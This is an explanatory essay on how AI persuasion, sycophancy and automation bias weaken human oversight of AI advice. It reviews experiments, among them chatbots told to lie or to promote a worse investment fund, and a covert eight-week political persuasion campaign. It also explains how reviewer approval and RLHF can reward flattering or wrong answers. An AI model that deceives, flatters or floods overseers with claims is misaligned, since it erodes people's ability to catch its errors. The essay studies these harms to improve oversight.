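# How persuasion, flattery and deference to machines limit human oversight of AI advice

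## What it means to oversee AI advice, and three ways it fails

Human oversight of AI advice means that a person, the overseer, judges what an AI system recommends and can reject or correct it before anyone acts on it. The advice may be an answer, a recommendation, a forecast or an argument. Regulators, hospitals and AI companies rely on oversight as a safeguard because they expect the overseer to catch enough of the machine's mistakes. There are three main reasons to doubt this: a good argument can move people toward a false claim, AI systems tend to agree with their users and flatter them, and people defer to machines that seem competent.

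### From the patient to the research lab

Most people who oversee AI advice have no training for it and probably don't think of themselves as overseers. One example is someone who pastes blood results into a chatbot and asks whether a raised reading matters. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health purpose, 25% to work out what is causing symptoms and 20% to understand lab results. Overseeing the chatbot's answer would mean comparing it with the normal range on the lab report, looking at a second source, or calling a nurse. Few people seem to do this. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, found that in a small sample of 63 crowd workers who got health information from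 chatbots, 12 cross-checked it and 30 followed the advice. Both rates were lower than for search engines and health websites, so the people who skipped the check were not simply believing everything.

In a hospital the role is more formal. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe oversight as monitoring a system's operation and output, and intervening when needed. One of their examples is software that highlights suspicious regions in a head CT scan and gives a probability of bleeding. A radiologist examines the same scan and overrides the software if it has missed a bleed or flagged one that isn't there. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. Under *Article 14* (European Commission), overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

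An override button is not enough for effective oversight. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation to see what needs changing, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. Persuasion, flattery and deference damage the overseer's knowledge while leaving the power to override intact.

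Overseeing AI advice is probably hardest inside the AI companies. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, with engineers directing and reviewing the work, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. OpenAI and Google also say that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. A researcher at one of these companies may have to approve an experiment that an AI system designed, coded, ran and wrote up.

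### Judging an adviser who knows more

Companies often build an AI system because it does something better than the experts, then appoint those experts to oversee it. Sterz and colleagues point out this irony, which is familiar from medical diagnosis. AI researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of supervising a system that may outperform its supervisors at the task. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes it as getting a weaker party to reliably supervise a stronger one.

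Some advice is easy to check. Finding the two prime factors of a large number is hard, but anyone with a calculator can multiply them to check the answer. A lawyer can look up a citation. Advice to operate on a patient now instead of waiting six months can't be checked so easily. An overseer who could work out the right answer alone would have little need for the advice. Other overseers have to judge it indirectly, by whether the argument is coherent, whether the adviser sounds confident, and whether it has been right before. A fluent system can give a coherent argument in a confident tone for a wrong answer as well as for a right one.

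Limited expertise is only part of the problem. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an AI agent can also act faster than a person can review what it did. Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of AI output will overwhelm human reviewers long before it exceeds experts' understanding, and Anthropic expects review to become the bottleneck if engineers can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. Bodkin and colleagues conclude that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless, but this is a slight overstatement. An engineer who runs a good set of tests on code she doesn't understand will still reject more bad code than good code, so her approval means something, and how much can be calculated.

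### Two kinds of mistake

An overseer can err by accepting wrong advice (over-reliance) or by rejecting correct advice (under-reliance). In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. A person can distrust a system and still have to use it, or trust it because it tends to agree with them. The false approval rate measures over-reliance as the share of wrong answers that an overseer accepts as right.

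Some researchers define over-reliance more strictly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts it only when a person had the right answer, received wrong advice and switched. Someone who was already wrong and accepts a wrong answer doesn't count, because the advice didn't make them wrong. This strict count isolates the harm the advice did, while the looser one suits the question of what a human check is worth, because a wrong answer that gets through is equally wrong whatever the reviewer thought beforehand.

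The two mistakes are rarely equally harmful. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) describes a community health worker using a chatbot. If she rejects a correct answer, the chatbot has only failed to help, and she falls back on her training, supervisors and peers, but if she accepts an incorrect one, she may give the wrong dose. This makes over-reliance the more dangerous error in her job. But the argument depends on the user having a decent alternative to the chatbot, and a patient alone at night who dismisses a correct warning to go to hospital has no supervisor to ask.

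### What an approval is worth

Suppose an AI system is wrong 10% of the time, and a reviewer reads each answer and approves or rejects it. How much safer is an approved answer than an unreviewed one? Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, settles this, and it is easiest to use with odds. A 90% chance of being right is odds of 9 to 1. The rule is

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{approved})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{approved})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{approved}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{approved}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

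The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the reviewer's approval is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 means the approval doesn't change the odds.

If 900 of 1,000 answers are right, and the reviewer approves 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, then the reviewer approves 855 right answers and 30 wrong ones. Approval raises the odds that an answer is right from 9:1 to 28.5:1, a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2. Of the 885 approved answers, 3.4% are wrong, about a third of the 10% error rate before review.

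| False approval rate | Likelihood ratio of an approval | Approved answers that are wrong | Share of all answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.2 | 3.4% | 88.5% |
| 60% | 1.6 | 6.6% | 91.5% |
| 95% | 1 | 10% | 95% |

In the bottom row, the reviewer accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so approval doesn't indicate whether an answer is right. Approved answers are wrong 10% of the time, the same as with no review. A manager who tracked only the approval rate, shown in the last column, would see it rise by just six or seven points while the review went from catching 70% of the errors to rejecting one answer in twenty at random.

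Rejecting more answers improves oversight only if the reviewer can tell right answers from wrong ones. A reviewer who rejects half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones seems strict, but if 10% of the answers were wrong before the review, 10% of the approved answers are still wrong.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, makes the same separation. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people looking for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. In the terms of *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), sensitivity is how far apart flawed and sound work look to the overseer, and the criterion is where the overseer draws the line between them. Sensitivity has a standard formula:

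$$d' = z(\text{share of wrong answers rejected}) - z(\text{share of right answers rejected})$$

where $z$ turns a share into a position on the bell curve. The three reviewers in the table score about 2.2, 1.4 and 0.

When sensitivity is above zero, stricter review lowers the share of approved answers that are wrong. If the best of the three reviewers were strict enough to reject 90% of wrong answers, only about 1.3% of approved answers would be wrong, but the reviewer would also reject about 19% of right answers instead of 5%. Only a reviewer who was better at telling right answers from wrong ones could lower the error rate this much without rejecting more right answers.

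Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, extend the idea to people who form their own opinion before seeing the advice. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of going with the AI when the two disagree. They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often, but who picks the best cases in which to follow it. The real person's loss relative to this ideal is discrimination loss. Any further loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall.

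Their split also explains how a person can appear to rely on an AI both too little and too much. A person working with an AI often does worse than the AI would alone, which suggests under-reliance, yet most of the losses can come from accepting wrong advice, which counts as over-reliance. Both can be true if the person follows the AI's advice at the wrong times. Accepting one wrong answer doesn't prove bad judgement, since someone who would be right 60% of the time alone may do well to accept advice from a system that is right 90% of the time.

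### How approval trains the systems

Besides using human approval to screen answers, developers use it to train the systems that produce them, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start with a language model that has already learned to predict text, have it write two or more answers to the same request, and ask people which answer they prefer. They then use many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's choices. The reward model gives each answer a score $r$, and in the usual formulation the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 means about 88%. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. In this basic form, the procedure gets information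 about what is true only through the raters. A wrong answer that they like as much as a right one therefore earns the same reward, and training also rewards agreement if raters like it.

### Persuadability, sycophancy and automation bias

These three faults are easy to run together, because each can end with a person accepting a wrong answer. They sit in different places.

Persuadability is a personal trait that describes how far someone's beliefs or choices move in response to a message, whether or not the message is true. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a trait by measuring susceptibility to persuasion with a questionnaire. For example, a saver thinks a certain fund is a bad buy, and a chatbot tells her she is mistaken and explains why. She follows each step of the argument, looks up the two figures it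 cites, finds them correct, and buys. But the argument left out the fees, and it moved her further than it should have. This wasn't flattery, because the chatbot contradicted her, or deference, because she checked what it gave her.

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user even when this makes its advice less accurate or its criticism less useful. It is a property of the system, so it can be present even when nobody is misled. Suppose a café owner shows a chatbot a business plan that counts the same revenue twice, and the chatbot calls the plan excellent. The response is sycophantic even if the owner ignores the praise and sends the spreadsheet to an accountant, who finds the error.

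Automation bias is the habit of relying on a machine's output, or on its lack of output, instead of checking the available evidence. It depends on both the machine and the person using it. For example, a pharmacist fills a prescription after the safety software raises no alert, without opening the patient's file, which lists the allergy on the first page. Neither persuasion nor flattery was involved. The same pharmacist might be very hard to persuade, and might well have opened the file if the software had been down.

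The faults also affect different parts of the calculation. Someone who is equally easy to persuade of true and false claims accepts both at similar rates, which moves the likelihood ratio toward 1. Automation bias does the same by pushing both acceptance rates toward 100%. Sycophancy can change the other term, the odds before any review, because a system that echoes its users makes their mistakes as well as its own. Users are also least likely to catch the mistakes they have already made themselves. Suppose, for illustration, that flattery doubled the AI's error rate to 20% and raised the reviewer's false approval rate from 30% to 60%. About 13.6% of approved answers would then be wrong, compared with 10% of the original system's answers with no reviewer.

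## How strongly AI can persuade people

An overseer who checks everything carefully is partly protected against deference, but careful reading also exposes her to the machine's arguments. If an AI system explains why an engineer's change will lock customers out of their accounts, the overseer should change her mind. But an AI system might persuade her just as strongly when it is wrong. Researchers have measured how much AI can change people's opinions, mostly on political topics.

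### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as changing people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as skipping that process by deceiving them. It helps to separate deception from manipulation, because each can occur without the other. Deception is trying to make someone believe something false, and it can work through ordinary reasoning. A seller who forges a safety certificate gives the buyer a reason that would be good if the certificate were real. Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement instead of informing it, and it need not involve a falsehood. A countdown clock on a booking site may be accurate and still serve to stop customers from comparing prices.

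A defence lawyer who makes a true but one-sided case doesn't deceive the jury, because jurors know the lawyer's role and will also hear from the prosecution. But a surgeon who described only the benefits of an operation would deceive the patient, who reasonably expects to hear about the risks. Most people probably consult a chatbot as they would a surgeon, so a one-sided answer can mislead them even if every sentence in it is true.

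It is harder still to classify the use of many accurate facts in quick succession. The listener could check any one of them but may not have time to check them all. AI persuaders in recent experiments made about 37 factual claims in roughly 15 minutes, which leaves under 25 seconds to read, weigh and answer each. This is still persuasion if the listener can pause, look things up and come back, but it becomes manipulation when the speaker is counting on the listener to give up on checking.

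Emotional appeals can be legitimate or deceptive. A charity that describes one hungry child appeals to pity, which is a fitting response to a hungry child. If the charity invents a midnight deadline for donations, the appeal is deceptive however good the cause. The cause might justify the deception, but the false deadline is still not a reason to donate.

Experiments on persuasion measure how far people's views move, but they rarely distinguish whether good reasons, a flood of facts or lies moved them. Lies can persuade; Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that models allowed to lie could strengthen belief in a conspiracy theory as well as weaken it.

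### AI against expert persuaders

Researchers usually ask people how much they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, have them talk to a persuader, and then ask again. They compare these answers with those of a control group that chatted about something neutral. Below, "points" means points on this scale unless otherwise noted.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used this method to compare AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 text conversations, and published their plans before collecting data. In the first three, each conversation was about one of ten UK policy proposals and typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell listeners whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The AI persuaders were commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6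 and GPT-5.4, instructed to argue from facts and evidence.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary crowd workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The proposals a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
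| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All of the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten proposals and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The AI still moved listeners by about 13 points, roughly one and a half times as far as the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

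The researchers coached the debaters by letting them practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. The debaters could also see how far each of their past conversations had moved the listener, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point. After the coaching, they wrote longer messages with 54% more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which could easily be chance.

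Limiting the AI to roughly human message length and speed worked much better. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of less than two points either way. Without those limits, the AI had produced 294 words in under a second, while the debaters had averaged 54 words a message and taken about 95 seconds to write each one.

The last experiment tested whether AI could persuade people to give money. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, listeners could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity. An earlier study by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had found fact-heavy conversations less effective at getting people to act, so the researchers told the AI to focus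 on what a donation would achieve. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of about 15 pence is more certain, though it measures how people used a bonus they had only just received.

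The set-up may have favoured the machine a little. The researchers disabled pasting, and the humans couldn't type while waiting for a reply, so they couldn't make up for slow typing with prepared text. All the persuaders were also strangers to their listeners, so they lacked the standing of a senior colleague who tells an overseer to ignore the machine.

### Why more facts seem to persuade more

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI is more persuasive than humans because it delivers more information in the same conversation. It made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed to human speed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a clear difference between AI and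 humans. Listeners' ratings also fit this explanation. When the AI was slowed, ratings of its arguments and of how much listeners had learned fell by about 12 points, while ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7.

A new claim seems to add much less to a long argument than to a short one. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings and came with 4.2 extra points, so each doubling added roughly 2.6 points if the added claims caused the whole increase.

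Nobody yet knows why the number of claims matters. Each claim might persuade people a little more, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener cares about. People might also treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. That would be the worst possibility for oversight, because an AI can pad any list. Discouragingly, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

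The slowed AI is also an imperfect test, because the researchers changed its speed, the length of its output and its number of claims all at once. *Just the Facts* (2026) separates some of these, using conversations in which an AI argued people out of conspiracy theories. Telling the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument sharply weakened the effect. Telling it to be brief roughly halved its output, from 1,226 words per conversation to 588, and cut its claims by about a third, with no detectable loss of persuasion. The quantity explanation may still hold, because at 2.6 points per doubling, losing a third of the claims should reduce persuasion by only about 1.5 points, and the margin of error on a similar comparison in the same study was about four points either way. Evidence clearly matters, but it is less certain whether additional facts help once an argument already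 contains many.

AI may also be more persuasive because people know they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people talked with a language model about questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some of them that it was another person. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, many people described an AI's position as fixed, which would leave little point in arguing with it. This can't easily explain why the AI beat the debaters, since those listeners weren't told what they were talking to, although some may have guessed. But it could add to AI's persuasiveness in oversight, where the overseer always knows that the adviser is a machine.

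### What makes a system more persuasive, and less accurate

An earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), examined why some AI systems persuade better than others. The researchers had 76,977 UK adults talk to 19 language models about 707 political issues. They varied the models' size, training and instructions, and the information they received about each listener. The table shows each gain beside the starting effect reported in the published version.

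| Change | Points added | Starting effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Persuasion training, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Persuasion training, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The persuasion training resembled RLHF but targeted changes of opinion instead of approval. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least a dozen candidate replies, and the listener saw only the highest-scoring one. This raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger commercial model. Training models to imitate successful conversations made them barely more persuasive.

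Personalisation, probably the feature people fear most, had little effect. Some versions of the AI were given the listener's opinion and reasons, along with their age, gender and party, but this information added no more than a point to their persuasive effect. Psychological techniques did no better. Telling the model to recast the argument in terms of the listener's moral values, or to use deep canvassing, a method human campaigners rely on, worked less well than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

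Two versions of GPT-4o, released about seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. They were about the same size, so the difference came from post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. The gain was larger than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. OpenAI presumably wasn't trying to make GPT-4o better at arguing about British policy, which suggests that training a model for something else can also make it more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

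Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims from the 2025 conversations and rated 81% accurate. When they told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The newer version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older one.

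The falsehoods don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, its accuracy dropped further but it became no more persuasive. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, offered a simpler explanation for the falsehoods: a model under pressure to produce more and more facts runs out of accurate ones.

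The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. In these conversations the AI made an average of 22.1 claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The average across all conditions was 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. So the listener got about 15 accurate claims instead of 5, and between 6 and 7 inaccurate ones instead of 1. Spot checks would often miss the inaccuracies, because someone who looked up three of the 22 claims at random would find all three accurate about a third of the time.

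### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to engage with an argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy, but only when the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

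The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Those 21 points are on a different scale from the 13 points by which AI moved listeners in the contest with the debaters. If answers on a 0–100 scale had a standard deviation of 30, for example, 0.36 standard deviations would be about 11 points. The open conversation was therefore roughly as persuasive as the conversations in the earlier experiments, and the disagreement is about how often such conversations happen.

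*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses a distinction from political science between receiving a message and accepting it. An argument that would convince half of those who hear it, but reaches only one person in fifty, convinces 1% of people. A chatbot that hides its aim has trouble getting its message received, because it can't recite dozens of facts about economic policy to someone who asked for a recipe. Timing may also have helped the open conversation, which came at the end, so its effect had less time to wear off.

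Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI is more persuasive than experts in studies, but that there is no evidence of it persuading people at scale in the real world.

This is good news about voters, who can ignore a chatbot, but much less reassuring about overseers, whose job is to read what the AI wrote. A doctor who opens an AI system's case for surgery has already received the message, so the result for the open conversation is more relevant. Overseers often read a report instead of chatting, but a written argument keeps most of the effect. In the 2025 experiments, a 200-word written message from an AI moved people by 6 to 7 points, and a conversation moved them 41% to 52%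 further. Argyle (2025) found little difference between interacting with an AI and reading a single generic message.

### How long the effects last

Most of the effect fades within months. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues returned to participants in the contest with the debaters and canvassers, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to detect. When listeners from the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

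These figures come from different models and different people, but together they suggest that persuasion fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If the change in opinion had kept fading at the first month's rate, it would have been too small to measure after ten months. The small effect that remained also makes it harder to argue that participants only said what the researchers wanted to hear.

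Doubt may be easier to create than confidence. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI lowered people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but found no sign that an AI could raise it. That could matter for an overseer who has spotted a mistake, because the AI might only need to make her unsure of her objection, rather than convince her that its answer was right.

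The persuasive effect of an argument fades with time, which protects a voter who hears it in spring and votes in autumn but does little for a reviewer who approves an AI's answer a minute after reading it. The surgeon has operated or the company has shipped the code before the effect wears off.

### From political opinions to an overseer's judgement

Political opinions are convenient for experiments but don't represent oversight well. A question such as whether to raise a tax has no correct answer, so a 13-point shift in opinion isn't an error. Many of an overseer's questions do have correct answers, so the overseer has something to check.

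Other differences make an overseer easier to persuade than a voter. People often hold political views out of loyalty, and the strongest loyalties seem hard to shift. In a US experiment that Smithsonian Magazine described, a chatbot arguing for the opposing candidate moved Trump supporters by almost four points and Harris supporters by a little over two. But an overseer may have no view on whether a drug dose or line of code is right until the AI offers one.

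In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among listeners who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew relatively little (7.0 points). But these listeners were survey participants, and knowing more about a housing policy is not comparable to a radiologist's training. A professional who answers for the decision may also read more sceptically than someone earning £12 an hour in a survey.

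Advice can also change what people do without improving their understanding. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, surveyed about 4,000 Americans and let some of them discuss inflation and their own finances with an AI assistant for up to five minutes. The AI generally recommended spending less. Its advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their understanding of the economic concepts largely unchanged. The advice may have been sensible, but an overseer who acted on an AI's recommendation in the same way would be approving something she understood no better than before.

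Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) describes the experiment closest to an overseer's task, in which 3,700 people chose between two investment funds that tracked the same index. One fund paid more in every possible outcome. When the researchers told a chatbot to promote the worse fund, the share of people who chose correctly fell from 64% to 34%. Telling people that the bank had a financial interest in their choice made no difference, although *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent weakened persuasion on political issues.

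Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of how an effect this large would change a review. A fall from 64% to 34% is a shift of about 0.77 standard deviations on the bell curve. Suppose the AI's arguments push the reviewer who approves 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones that far toward approval on every answer. She would then approve about 99% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the share of approved answers that are wrong would rise from 3.4% to 6.3%. She could still tell right answers from wrong ones as well as before, and in principle she could cancel the effect by being stricter, but she would have to know how far the arguments had moved her.

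## Whether people can tell good advice from bad

An AI system that changes an overseer's mind helps her if it does so mostly when it is right. The truth advantage measures how much more successful a persuader is when arguing for a true claim than for a false one. If it is large, an overseer can be easy to persuade and still approve far more right answers than wrong ones. If it is zero, she is as likely to approve a wrong answer as a right one, so her approval is no evidence that an answer is right (a likelihood ratio of 1). Some psychologists make a serious argument that people are good at telling true claims from false ones.

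### The case that people are hard to fool

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. They describe vigilance as the opposite of blind trust, not of trust, and compare it to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust each other not to collide, but only because everyone watches the others a little, and more closely when someone behaves oddly.

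Hugo Mercier, a co-author, set out the evolutionary argument on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Communication lasts only if both sides gain from it on average. If listening had done people more harm than good, they would have evolved to stop listening. But humans rely on communication far more than chimpanzees do, so they must have some way of sorting good information from bad. Mercier, who developed this view in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), calls it "open vigilance", because checking information lets people accept more of it.

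People check whether a claim is plausible. This takes little effort, because understanding a statement already brings related beliefs to mind. Someone who hears that her doctor friend is 22 will remember how long medical training takes, and will doubt either the speaker or the friend's qualifications. People also check whether the source is competent and well-meaning, and they start young. Sperber and colleagues cite experiments in which three-year-olds preferred informants who had been accurate before, and four-year-olds expected a dishonest informant to give false information. However, people are bad at spotting lies from a speaker's behaviour, even when they have been trained and even when the liar is a three-year-old. An overseer therefore probably loses little because an AI adviser has no face to read.

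A speaker who can't rely on trust can still offer reasons. Mercier says people readily drop a strong but wrong intuition about a logic puzzle when someone shows them a good argument for the right answer. He thinks the more common failure is rejecting accurate information. In his view, people who refuse vaccines have heard the correct account somewhere and didn't believe it. *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021) similarly argues that vigilance leads people to reject messages that clash with their prior beliefs.

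Mercier accepts that modern media differ greatly from anything our ancestors faced, and that people make mistakes as a result. But he thinks that in everyday conversation with friends and colleagues, people are mostly right about when to change their minds.

Sperber and colleagues call several of their own assumptions speculative, and the evolutionary argument doesn't fully cover AI. In one of Mercier's examples, a gazelle jumps on the spot to show wild dogs that it could outrun them. The dogs can rely on this signal because a sick gazelle can't produce it. A fluent technical explanation used to be a somewhat similar signal, because it was hard to give without knowing the subject, but a language model can also give one for a wrong answer.

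### Advisers with visible motives

People do seem to judge an adviser's motives well when they can see them. In *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025), 626 US adults read about someone recommending a credit card, a house or a medicine. For the credit card, the recommender was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and stood to gain a referral bonus of between nothing and 1,000 dollars. The paper models a speaker who weighs two rewards:

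$$R_{\text{joint}}(a)=\lambda R_L(a)+(1-\lambda)R_S(a)$$

Here $a$ is the listener's action, $R_L$ is what the listener gains from it and $R_S$ is what the speaker gains. The weight $\lambda$ runs from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely altruistic one. A rational listener infers why the speaker made the recommendation. If a stranger gets 1,000 dollars when the listener signs up for a card, the bonus is enough to explain the advice, so the advice is weak evidence that the card is good. The same bonus matters less if the speaker is the listener's partner, because $\lambda$ is higher.

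Participants' average ratings of the recommended option followed this model closely, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 across the 16 combinations of speaker and incentive. They also trusted advice more when the listener shared the speaker's incentive.

This is good evidence that people can reason about motives, but the task was easy. Participants read the exact size of each bonus and rated all 16 combinations, which made them easy to compare. AI advice seldom comes with a stated commission, and even when it does, people may ignore the commission, as they did in the experiment with the two investment funds.

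### Five conversations with an adviser

Jones and colleagues ran a harder test, in which people had to judge an AI adviser whose motives they couldn't see. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. Many of the questions had counterintuitive answers. One was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone in a canoe moves a rock from the canoe into the water. It falls, but only 19% of students got this right in a trial run, and they averaged 47% on all 30 questions, slightly worse than guessing.

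Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer and allowed to lie. In the first four conversations it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, which gave it a track record. In the fifth it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers counted how often participants switched. Some participants received ground-truth feedback, which means that after every conversation they learned the correct answer from a source independent of the adviser.

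The four experiments varied this design:

- **Experiment 1** gave 123 students feedback. The final conversation was about a question they felt very unsure of, and the adviser was right about half the time.
- **Experiment 2** repeated this with 128 students and no feedback.
- **Experiment 3** assigned 420 students to feedback or no feedback at random. The final question was the one they had answered most confidently and correctly, so the adviser was always wrong. Half of the groups saw only a one-line hint that stated an answer without giving reasons.
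- **Experiment 4** gave 263 adults feedback and paired them with either GPT-5 or another participant who had the same instructions. The final question was one they felt sure of, rightly or wrongly.

The table shows how often participants ended the final conversation with the adviser's answer.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
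|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: one-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: one-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

### What people learned from a track record

With feedback, people distinguished good advisers from bad ones. In Experiment 3, they followed the helpful adviser 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, people followed the unhelpful adviser more often (48% versus 38%), but each group had only about 50 people, so this difference could easily be chance. The result was similar in Experiment 2, where the rates were 90% for an adviser that had been right four times and 89% for one that had been wrong four times.

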